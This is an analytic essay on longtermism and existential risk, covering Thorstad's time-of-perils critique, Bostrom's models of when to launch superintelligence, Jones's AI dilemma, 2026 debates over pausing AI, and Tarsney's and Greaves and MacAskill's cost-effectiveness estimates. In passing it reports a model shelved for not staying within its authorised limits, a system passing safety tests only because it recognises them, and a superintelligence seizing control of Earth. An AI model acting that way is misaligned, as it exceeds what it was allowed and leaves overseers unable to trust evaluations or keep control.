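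The period of high risk would end with what Toby Ord calls "existential security", a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. *What is existential security* explains that the risk doesn't have to reach zero, but it must either keep trending downwards or be extremely low and roughly stable. A low, stable risk delays catastrophe but still makes it practically certain eventually. If the risk falls fast enough, humanity might avoid catastrophe forever. For example, if it started at 20% and halved every century, humanity would have a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. If it were instead 20% divided by the number of the century (20%, 10%, 6.7% and so on), catastrophe would still be certain eventually, and the chance of surviving a million centuries would be about 5%.

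The case for lock-in is the best-developed reason to think AGI could provide such security. Finnveden and colleagues thought the arguments supported at least a 20% probability that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. But the same methods could preserve a tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. The large gains in the table therefore require institutions that are good as well as durable.

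Thorstad says little about any of this. In a footnote, *High risk, low reward* sets aside the argument that AI could end the period of high risk, because it depends on conceptual and empirical questions about AI that he could not settle in one paper. In the forum discussion, he says that the case for reducing existential risk may end up depending heavily on views about AI, so it is very important to get them right. He is also sceptical of the singularity, the idea that AI could improve itself until it far surpassed people, and is Haimes's guest in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed is some evidence that AI can accelerate its own development, but it doesn't show that this would lead to a system able to manage every other threat.

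### Could settling other worlds provide safety?

A civilisation on many worlds could survive the loss of any one of them. If ten worlds each had an independent 20% chance of destruction in a century, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in 10 million. But if there were also a 1% chance of an event that destroyed every world at once, the total risk could not fall below 1%, however many worlds people settled.

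Thorstad thinks the largest risks are of this second kind. Space settlement would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts natural risk over the next hundred years at only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risk. Most of that total comes from dangers such as engineered diseases and misaligned AI. Thorstad thinks a superintelligence that had taken control of the Earth could probably also deal with a few colonists on Mars. Settlements light years apart might have years to prepare for a threat from elsewhere, but he expects building enough of them to take many millennia.

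One of Thorstad's commenters is more optimistic and imagines the number of colonies doubling every century, which would produce about a million in twenty centuries. Thorstad replies that even the nearest star system is more than four light years away, and that each settlement would need enough people and supplies to survive. The commenter points out that colonies could occupy asteroids and artificial habitats, so the first doublings would not require a trip to another star.

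AGI affects this disagreement partly because it could make settlement much faster. Also, if misaligned AI is a danger people face only once, the risks that remain after a successful transition are the ones that distance reduces most. Settlement could then help keep risk low after AGI, even if it offered little protection during the transition. Another commenter warns that sending weapons across astronomical distances may be easier than building trust across them, so adding colonies could also create more enemies.

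### Will new technology keep creating new dangers?

Pessimists think existential risk is high because people have invented technologies that could destroy civilisation. Thorstad asks why the risk should fall while technology is still advancing rapidly. Future inventions may be far more destructive than today's.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares our species to an adolescent who could grow up by acquiring "civilisational virtues" such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad replies that they give few details, and he considers how much unity might help. If all countries acted as one to protect everyone, a country with 5% of the world's people would be trying to protect twenty times as many people as before. China and India, which each have more than 15%, would be trying to protect less than seven times as many. But the pessimist needs risk to fall 2,000-fold,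 from 20% to 0.01%. Unity could reduce risk by more than this comparison suggests, for example by ending arms races, but nobody has shown that it would reduce it enough.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a reason to think that new technology could increase the risk. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or grey (technologies with mixed effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories, but physicists could not have known this in advance. If anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery, some people would have destroyed cities.

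The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless society changes fundamentally. Today, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that a few would use almost any weapon. Bostrom doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, but he thinks that if it is, safety would require extremely effective policing and global governance, which could themselves go badly wrong.

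AGI could help to supply both, partly through the cheap AI surveillance described earlier. But it would also draw balls from the urn much faster. Suppose twenty dangerous inventions remain, each with a 20% chance of destroying us. We would have about a 1% chance of surviving them all, whether they arrived over twenty centuries or twenty years. Shortening the dangerous period would therefore not improve our chances unless AGI also made each invention safer or prevented people from making it. However, the urn might contain few black balls, and a civilisation that had discovered nearly everything possible would face no new ones.

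### Would richer societies buy more safety?

In a 2020 paper, Leopold Aschenbrenner gave an economic reason to expect risk to fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, and they would lose more in a catastrophe. They should therefore spend a growing share of their resources on safety. Some economists think pollution follows this pattern, rising as poor countries industrialise and falling once they are rich. They call this an environmental Kuznets curve.

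In Aschenbrenner's model, one group of workers produces consumption goods, C, and another produces safety, H. Existential risk at a given time is:

δ × Cᵋ × H⁻ᵝ

Here δ is a constant, ε measures how strongly consumption raises risk, and β measures how strongly safety lowers it. If ε and β are both 1, doubling consumption while quadrupling safety halves the risk. Aschenbrenner proves that if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough and ε isn't much larger than β, the best policy eventually makes risk fall exponentially towards zero. Humanity would then have a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

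Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has several objections. Consumption may be the main cause of climate risk, but the larger dangers from AI and engineered diseases come from technology itself. Safety work can also create danger. A technology that could deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also send one towards it, and Ord thinks research on it might do more harm than good. Finally, the result assumes that societies choose the best policy. Safety benefits the whole world, including people not yet born, so each country has an incentive to leave the cost to others.

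Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell later revised the model in *Existential Risk and Growth*. In their version, advances in technology can create or reduce risk, and people can give up consumption to be safer, which partly answers the objection about technology. The risk still rises and then falls under good policy. But the model can't predict whether governments and AI companies will choose good policy, and the competition between developers described earlier is a reason to doubt that they will. AGI could produce enough wealth within a few years to make safety affordable, but the institutions that decide how to spend it might take much longer to change.

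### How confident do longtermists need to be?

A longtermist doesn't need to be sure that risk will fall. In Thorstad's main example, if there is a 50% chance that risk falls to 0.01% after two centuries, and it otherwise stays at 20%, the 10% cut is worth about 80*v*. With a 1% chance, the cut is worth about 1.7*v*. If the later risk were one in a billion per century, even a 1% chance of reaching it would make the cut worth 160,000*v*. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* uses this kind of reasoning against another of his papers. It supposes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable and a 10% chance of getting there without some other catastrophe, and concludes that these doubts make work on reducing risk only about 100 times less valuable.

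Thorstad accepts that even a one-in-a-million chance that a strong enough version of the time of perils hypothesis is true could give astronomical value on many assumptions. He replies that longtermists also have to discount for other doubts, such as whether the future will be good, and that these discounts together may eventually cancel out the astronomical value. He also thinks the hypothesis would deserve a probability below one in a million if we had no specific argument for it, because it is unusual for any quantity to stay moderate for a long time, rise sharply, then soon almost vanish and stay that way forever, as risk would have to do.

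Some of his commenters find this far too confident. Humanity's long survival suggests that the risk was low for most of its history, and it would be surprising if a sudden rise were permanent. Others answer that slow cycles, random drift and rare sudden jumps would all tend to keep the risk high for a long time. It seems hard to justify odds of a million to one in either direction without looking at particular technologies.

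A permanent fall in risk is harder to defend than a temporary one. Suppose the risk drops to 0.01% per century after two centuries but returns to 20% for one century in every fifty. The safe future is then worth about 244*v* instead of 9,999*v*, and the gain from the original 10% cut falls from 160*v* to about 4*v*. An AI system that kept the peace for 5,000 years and then failed would provide very little of the value that longtermists hope for.

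Averaging also creates a subtler problem. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world is fragile, with a risk of 39.9% in every century, and a 50% chance that it is robust, with a risk of 0.1% this century and 0.01% in each century afterwards. The average risk this century is 20%, and there is an even chance of a long, safe future. But cutting this century's risk by 10% gains only 0.1*v* in the fragile world, because another catastrophe soon follows, and about 1*v* in the robust world, because there is little risk to remove. The average gain is about 0.55*v*, not 80*v*.

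Reducing risk has astronomical value only if the same world is in real danger now and would be safe later. AGI could create that situation, because the technology that threatens us could also protect us, but it might not. If alignment is easy, we may reach safety without much extra effort, and if it is nearly impossible, extra effort may achieve little. Extra effort helps most in the cases in between. A commenter on *Contra Thorstad* notes that this makes the argument more demanding than it first seemed, since people have to believe both that AI is extremely dangerous and that, if handled well, it could remove nearly every other danger.

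### Could a short future still be worth a great deal?

Longtermists could also drop the time of perils hypothesis and argue instead that later centuries will be far more valuable than this one. In Thorstad's growth models, value rises gradually, but AGI might cause a sudden jump by making it possible to create vast numbers of digital minds. A forum commenter responding to Thorstad suggests that, judging by available energy, this century may have less than a billionth of the value a later one could have.

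Suppose every century after this one is worth a billion times as much, and the risk stays at 20% per century forever. Humanity would still probably die out within a few centuries, but cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, would gain 0.02 × 4 billion *v*, or 80 million *v*. If the increase in value came only after fifty centuries at the same risk, the gain would be about 1,400*v*. If the increase were also a thousandfold instead of a billionfold, the gain would be about 0.1*v*, the same as in Thorstad's simple model.

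## Should AGI arrive sooner or later?

If a successful AGI would protect people from other dangers, delaying it leaves them exposed for longer. Delay also postpones cures for diseases that kill people every day, but it gives researchers more time to make AGI safe. How long to wait depends heavily on whether we count future generations or only people alive now.

### What a delay costs on the total view

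In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that safety matters far more than speed, even though a vast number of potential lives are lost while space remains unsettled. He reasoned that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

He states this result without a derivation, but a simple one is available. Suppose a settled universe would remain usable for *T* years, each equally valuable, and humanity has a probability *P* of getting there. The expected value is P × T. A delay of *d* years that raises *P* by 0.01 breaks even when:

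(P + 0.01)(T − d) = P × T, so d = 0.01T / (P + 0.01)

Since P + 0.01 cannot exceed 1, the break-even delay *d* is at least 1% of *T*. Galaxies last for billions of years, but even if *T* is only 1 billion years, *d* is at least 10 million years. If the extra percentage point raised the chance of success from 49% to 50%, *d* would be 20 million years. Ord's figures on the expanding universe support a similar conclusion, since it would take about 50 million years for 1% of the affectable universe to move out of reach.

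The result holds only if the future is long and fairly safe. In Thorstad's model with a permanent 20% risk per century, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth only about five years of civilisation at its present value. The calculation also assumes that the delay itself does no harm. No one is proposing to wait millions of years, so on the total view the lost time matters very little compared with whether waiting improves humanity's chance of survival.

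### When should humanity stop waiting?

A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end civilisation while people were still making AGI safe. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that delay tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with other existential risks, and to raise it otherwise. But if research couldn't reduce the risk from AI, waiting would achieve nothing, however high that risk was.

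Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cites a minimal model by Damon Binder that compares rates instead. If people launch superintelligence after *t* years, their chance of a good outcome is:

S(t) = e^(−mt) × (1 − p(t))

Here *m* is the yearly risk of catastrophe from everything except the launch (the state risk), and *p* is the risk from the launch itself (the transition risk). Waiting another year helps as long as it raises the chance of a safe launch, 1 − *p*, by a larger percentage than *m*. The best time to launch is when that percentage gain has fallen to *m*. If research reduces the launch risk at a steady proportional rate *r*, this happens when *p* has fallen to *m* / (*m* + *r*).

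Ord's estimates imply a risk of very roughly 0.07% a year from dangers other than AI. If *m* is 0.1% and researchers remove a tenth of the remaining launch risk each year, people should wait until that risk is about 1%. If the launch risk starts at 20%, the wait would be 29 years.

A government that feared destruction by a rival might launch sooner. If it put its own yearly risk at 1%, under the same rule it would launch after 8 years, with a 9% chance of catastrophe for everyone. Safety research could then backfire, because that government might launch once a new technique cut the launch risk from 12% to 8%, when humanity would have done better to wait.

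### If only existing people count

On a person-affecting view, humanity has to survive and the people alive now have to live long enough to benefit. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom considered what this view implies. If nobody alive today would ever benefit from space settlement, each of them would lose about 40 years of life on average in an extinction. He thought this loss comparable to those from poverty and disease, so reducing existential risk would be one important cause among several. But if existing people had even a 1% chance of living to see space settled, some might gain billions of years of life. Old age would threaten that prospect as much as extinction would, so people with this view have to balance safety against speed.

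His 2026 paper puts numbers on the balance, using more modest benefits. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If an immediate launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it lengthens expected life when:

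(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

The threshold depends on what medicine could achieve. If AGI added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to 33%. Bostrom rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal heart condition.

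A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's fuller model, people who launch after *t* years can expect to live for:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t)) / m₁

The yearly death rate is m₀ (1/40) before the launch and m₁ (1/1,400) after a successful one. The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the time they can expect to live after a successful launch, multiplied by the chance that they survive until the launch and the chance that it succeeds. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

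Bostrom's rule is nearly the same as Binder's, but it uses an individual's 2.5% yearly risk of death instead of humanity's 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe. That difference is the main reason the two moral views lead to such different recommendations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the recommended wait is 29 years under Binder's rule and 8 months under Bostrom's. The table applies Bostrom's formula to other cases.

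| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 18 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |
| Highest risk worth taking | 69% | 32% | 19% | 3% |

Very slow safety progress favours launching AGI early because waiting does little to reduce the risk. Very fast progress also keeps the best wait short because the safety work is soon done. The best wait is longest when progress is moderate and the starting risk is high.

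Discounting future years usually lengthens the best wait, because distant centuries count for less than the danger of dying soon. With a 50% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, a 3% discount rate raises the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after AGI were also twice as good, the wait would fall to 6.7 years, since an impatient person would want that life sooner. Even if life became infinitely better, waiting 3.6 years would still be worthwhile to improve the chance of reaching it. Aversion to risk lengthens the wait, and few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once.

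The best launch date also varies from person to person. With 10% yearly progress on safety, someone with 10 years left to live should accept a 48% risk, while someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 13%. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

### Hurry to AGI, then pause

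So far the model assumes that people could launch AGI today and that safety improves steadily. Bostrom thinks safety research will be most productive after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely, when researchers can test the real system and use it in their work. He assumes that safety will then improve very rapidly for a few weeks or months, fast for about a year, at roughly the pre-AGI pace for several years, and very slowly after that.

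On these assumptions, the best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years. In some scenarios, people should also speed up the work that leads to AGI to reach the productive period sooner. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Tests could help developers decide when to end the pause. In one version of the model, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time. Tests like this would expose a terrible system fairly quickly, but could not reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Bostrom concludes that developers should launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, rather than choose a date in advance. This assumes that they would act on bad results, and that the system would not behave well merely because it recognised a test.

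Hurrying to AGI and then pausing is a dangerous strategy if developers never pause, because the pause is what justifies the hurry. Bostrom says it is unclear who is ahead in AI and that any lead is a few months. The developer who reaches AGI first might therefore not have time to pause.

### What the model leaves out

Bostrom sets aside future generations, the moral status of digital minds and several other subjects. He also assumes that success extends everyone's life and that failure means death. The model leaves out a regime that kept most people alive in misery, which would be worse than either. He says the analysis does not by itself support any policy.

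The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this disclaimer inadequate. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which he makes the bold claim that we should hurry towards superintelligence and, when challenged, retreats to the modest claim that a particular moral view implies this. The charge is partly fair. Bostrom says in the subtitle and introduction that he is considering only existing people, but he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that it is appropriate only on that view.

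Häggström also objects that the model counts people's wellbeing and largely ignores what they want. He expects most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000. He would require consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and is shocked that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Requiring a majority would stop a few executives from risking everyone's lives, but it would not settle how to treat a dying minority who wanted to take the risk because they would die during a delay.

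In an online discussion of the paper, one critic told Bostrom that the person-affecting view ignores something nearly everyone cares about, since practically any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the view as a complete account of morality, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible one. He also said that governments spend far more on their living citizens than on distant generations. That is true, but someone can care less about future people and still care whether any exist.

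Another participant pointed out that, in the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than killing 97% of people so that the rest can live 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, even though its survivors could have descendants. Bostrom answered that 97% is only the risk below which life expectancy rises, not the level of risk that is acceptable. He also thought that deliberately killing people might differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected numbers were the same.

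Even modest concern for later generations justifies a much longer wait. Suppose the starting risk is 50%, it falls by 10% a year, and people would give up a tenth of their expected years to make humanity safer. They could then wait 19.6 years instead of 9.4, which would cut the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

People might also extend their lives without AGI. If treatments for ageing were on the way, far fewer people would die while waiting for AGI. Bostrom considers this possibility in a variation on the model but doesn't estimate how likely it is. In the discussion, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer for AGI.

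### Would faster growth be worth the risk?

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that he published in a journal the next year as *The AI Dilemma*, starts from wealth instead of lifespan. Suppose advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but also brings a 1% yearly risk of extinction. People should keep using it until:

Value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk

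The right-hand side is 10% / 1%, or 10. Americans consume about $40,000 a year and value a year of life at about $250,000, so the left-hand side is now about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra consumption. How quickly it rises depends on the shape of the utility function, which describes how much satisfaction people get from consumption.

If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, as many economists think it does, they should stop after 4.5 years, with a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly extinction risk is 2%, they shouldn't use the AI at all.

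In a second model, the whole extinction risk comes at once. With the utility function in which extra consumption loses value faster, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7%, because consumption can provide only so much satisfaction. But if AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would rise to 30%. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both concern how long people live.

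Giving more weight to the distant future has opposite effects in different versions of this model. Without medical benefits, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, as most longtermists would expect. With them, it rises above 90%, because Jones holds the birth rate constant, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. This result need not contradict Bostrom's 2003 argument, because Jones compares using a dangerous AI with never having its benefits. If people could get the same benefits from a safer AI 50 years later, someone who cared about the distant future would wait. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until safety work can reduce the risk no further. Tom Houlden extended the model to include delay in *The AI Dilemma*. In 2025 he corrected an error in his code and found that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

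### Would never building AGI forfeit the best futures?

Some longtermists argue that refusing to build AGI would itself be an existential catastrophe. If humanity stayed on Earth until an asteroid or supervolcano wiped it out, nearly all the future lives in the larger estimates given earlier would never exist.

This argument assumes that people could not settle space without AGI. They would certainly find it harder, but they might have a million years to try, and the technology they would need breaks no known physical law. A permanent ban on AGI would probably rule out a future full of digital minds, however, because software that could think like a person would itself be AGI, or very close to it.

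If one generation refuses to build AGI, its descendants can still choose to build it, whereas extinction would leave no one to make that choice. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a ban with no end date, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

Waiting forever to launch AGI would be a mistake if other risks never fell, because even a small constant risk would almost certainly end civilisation eventually. Almost any AGI launch would be better than that. Never launching AGI makes sense only if people could become safe without it, or if it would almost certainly destroy them.

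The serious worry about a temporary ban is that it might become permanent. Bostrom suggests that the people in charge might always be too young and healthy to feel any urgency, and that a tightly enforced global ban would leave nowhere for development to continue. Suppose launching now has a 20% risk, and a long ban would reduce it to 5%. If the only other danger is that the ban never ends, the ban improves humanity's prospects if the chance of that is below about 16%. A ban that each generation had to renew would be much less likely to last forever than one enforced by a permanent world authority.

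### The 2026 dispute over pace

Häggström's essay also criticised Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had described many ways AI could go terribly wrong, but insisted on pressing ahead. In September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that companies should pace development and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

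Companies had already started to slow some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that in September the company shelved the planned release of another model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

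Bostrom considers pauses by a leading developer relatively attractive because they need no new enforcement system and end when a rival catches up. OpenAI also acted on evidence about particular systems, as his testing model recommends. But pauses this short do little for general safety. If researchers reduce a 20% risk by a tenth each year, a two-week pause would lower it only to 19.9%. A short pause is useful mainly for fixing a known fault, or if safety research is reducing risk much faster than that.

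Longer pauses need cooperation between companies or governments, and Bostrom lists many ways they could go wrong. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so that AI advanced abruptly when it ended. Pausing too early could also make people less willing to accept a later pause, though this concern is weaker now than in 2023 because some forecasters expect AGI within two years. Bostrom doesn't say how likely any of these failures are, and several depend on how governments design the pause. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their main data centres were idle.

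Such an agreement remains politically difficult. President Trump promised in late September never to hold AI back, according to the Associated Press report *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). In November, METR found that AI progress at Anthropic was running about twice as fast as in earlier years. If rivals have sped up as much, a company that pauses alone for a month now falls about as far behind as it would have in two months at the old pace. Faster progress would also leave less time for safety work before AGI arrives, unless AI speeds up that work by as much.

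## Can people today predictably improve the far future?

Arguments about when to launch AGI assume that people can tell, at least roughly, which choices would make the far future better. But most effects of an action may fade within decades, and the ones that last may be impossible to foresee. Greaves and MacAskill discuss a "washing-out hypothesis", which says that the expected difference between two actions shrinks so fast over time that their near-term effects matter most. They think this is true of some decisions, but not of how a society spends its money.

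### Why effects might fade

Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* collects several reasons for pessimism. Forecasts become less accurate over longer periods, and one study of technology forecasts found that the long-term ones did worse than random guessing. Tiny differences in a complex system, such as the weather, can grow into huge ones. There are also few historical examples of people correctly predicting the effects of their actions centuries later. But nobody has a collection of forecasts for more than a century ahead, so the evidence covers far shorter periods than longtermists care about.

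To make a lasting improvement, people must be able to raise the chance that the world ends up in a better state rather than a worse one. The world must tend to stay in the better state once it gets there. It must also tend to stay in the worse one, because otherwise the improvement would soon have happened anyway. For example, a campaign that permanently ends a cruel practice ten years before it would have died out prevents only ten years of it.

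Tarsney thinks that if people today can't predictably improve the far future, the main reason is probably that they lack knowledge, not power. He imagines an ordinary person who knows how likely every possible action is to have each of its effects. This person could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders, with enough new mathematical theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it.

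### Tarsney's model

Tarsney compares two grants of $1 million. One pays for public health work in poor countries, which he estimates would save about 333 lives and provide 10,000 years of healthy life. He counts this as 1 unit of value. The other reduces existential risk, and he counts only the benefits that come more than 1,000 years from now. Their expected value is:

V = p × ∫ [vₑ + vₛ × n(t)] × e^(−rt) dt

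The integral adds up the value of each year *t*, starting 1,000 years from now and ending at time *T*.

| Symbol | Meaning | Tarsney's value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Increase in the chance that civilisation survives the next 1,000 years | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| vₑ | Value of civilisation on Earth, per year | 600,000 units |
| vₛ | Value of civilisation around each settled star, per year | 30,000 units |
| n(t) | Number of stars settled by year *t*, at a tenth of the speed of light | Grows with *t*³ |
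| T | Time when the last stars burn out | 10¹⁴ years |
| r | Yearly rate of events that cancel the grant's effect | Varies |

Tarsney estimates *p* by supposing that if everyone on Earth worked only on humanity's survival for 1,000 years, they would raise the chance of success by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work. He thinks the resulting estimate is almost certainly far too low, and chose it to be unfavorable to longtermism. His figure for each star assumes 300 million people living much as we do now.

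The term e^(−rt) is the probability that nothing has cancelled the grant's effect by year *t*. A later catastrophe would cancel it by destroying the civilisation the grant had helped to save. Aliens could also cancel it if they would have settled the same region after our extinction, and so could another intelligent species that evolved on Earth, because either would have built a civilisation without the grant. Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events".

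If humanity never leaves the Solar System, the value per year stays constant and the formula reduces to roughly:

V = p × vₑ / r = 0.000000012 / r

If humanity settles space, the number of stars it reaches grows with the cube of time. While settlement is confined to the Milky Way and most of the value comes from other stars, V is about 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ / r⁴. The existential risk grant is therefore 10,000 times more valuable if cancelling events are ten times rarer. In the table, a value above 1 means this grant does more expected good than the health grant.

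| Cancelling events | Value with space settlement | Value if confined to the Solar System |
|---|---|---|
| One per 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| One per 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.000012 |
| One per 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| One per 100,000 years | 33,200 | 0.0012 |
| One per million years | 47 million | 0.012 |
| One per 100 million years | 450 billion | 1.2 |

With space settlement, the existential risk grant is the better choice if cancelling events happen less than about once every 7,400 years (0.000135 times a year). Tarsney thinks the true rate is plausibly, but not obviously, below this. Without settlement, they have to happen less than once every 83 million years (0.000000012 times a year). He calls this extremely demanding, since the chance that another intelligent species would evolve on Earth might alone exceed it.

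Thorstad's disagreement with believers in a time of perils matters here too. A permanent 20% risk per century is about 0.2% a year, and at that rate the existential risk grant does much worse than the alternative in both versions. At 0.01% per century, or one event per million years, it does 47 million times better than the alternative if people settle space.

The result also depends heavily on *p*. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety, explained below, implies that $1 million cuts existential risk by one part in 100 million, which is 500,000 times Tarsney's figure. If we put that into his model, the existential risk grant does more expected good even in a civilisation confined to the Solar System, as long as cancelling events happen less than about once every 170 years. This assumes that a civilisation that survives this century will also survive the next nine. People who disagree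 about longtermism may therefore disagree about how much a grant can reduce risk now, as well as about how long its effects last.

### Uncertainty about the rate

Nobody knows the true rate, and averaging the existential risk grant's value over the possible rates favours longtermism. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be one event per 1,000 years or one per 100,000. At the average rate, about one per 2,000 years, the grant would be worth only about 0.005. But the average of its values at the two rates is about 16,600, nearly all of it from the lower rate, at which civilisation is stable.

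Tarsney's 2020 draft of the paper applies this reasoning to several inputs at once. It assigns probabilities of at least one in a thousand to space settlement, one in a thousand to a rate below one event per million years, one in a hundred to travel at 80% of the speed of light, and one in a million to a future in which digital minds use most of each star's energy. Even with these low probabilities, the existential risk grant does more than 10 billion times as much expected good as the draft's benchmark, cash transfers to very poor people.

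Tarsney concludes that longtermism survives this challenge if we simply maximise expected value. But on some reasonable views about the world, it survives only because of tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs (see the next section). His lower bounds are also judgement calls. In a footnote to the published version of his paper (2023), Tarsney reports that an anonymous reviewer might give the digital minds or the fast travel a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney calls this overconfident but admits that the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

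The draft also describes challenges that the model leaves out. One is that a civilisation might last for billions of years while its institutions and values shift unpredictably between good and bad. If the good and bad balanced out, saving the civilisation would have a lasting effect but no expected value. Another is that events may be too chaotic to predict even decades ahead, in which case even the model's tiny *p* would be too high.

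The draft suggests that preventing extinction will usually have longer-lasting effects than reforming institutions or values, because later generations can undo a reform or achieve it themselves. AGI could change this if it let people make values permanent.

### Comparing AI safety with bednets

Greaves and MacAskill calculate how much good money spent on AI safety might do. At about $4,000 a life, antimalarial bednets save 0.025 lives for every $100. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction. They also assume that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. The reduction in risk is therefore:

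0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or one in 100,000

With 10¹⁴ future lives, that comes to 100 lives per $100, as in the earlier donation example. They make similar estimates for preventing pandemics and for finding the remaining large asteroids near Earth.

| Lives saved per $100 | If 10²⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic prevention | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
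| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The bednet figure leaves out effects on the far future, which could be good or bad. Asteroid detection has the best evidence of the three longtermist options, because astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth and what it costs to look for them. It also has the lowest estimated benefit of the three, and on the lowest estimate of future lives it does about 1/800 as much good as bednets. Only AI safety beats bednets in every column, but its figures have the least evidence.

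Surveys of experts have usually put the chance of catastrophe above 0.1%, which gives that figure some support. Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence on how cost-effective AI safety work is, so the claim that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes is a guess. Their estimate also dates from 2021, when the only major foundation focused on AI risk spent less than $30 million a year on it. If funders have since paid for the best projects, the next billion dollars will reduce the risk by less.

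With 10¹⁴ future lives, AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as bednets. The comparison reverses if the product of the three inputs is more than 4,000 times too high, for example if each input is about 16 times too high. With 10¹⁸ lives, the product would have to be more than 40 million times too high. Greaves and MacAskill give an example of a reversal in which the future holds 10¹⁴ lives, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion prevents 0.001% of such catastrophes. AI safety would then save 0.001 lives per $100, while bednets would save 25 times as many. They consider this combination unreasonable but accept that others disagree.

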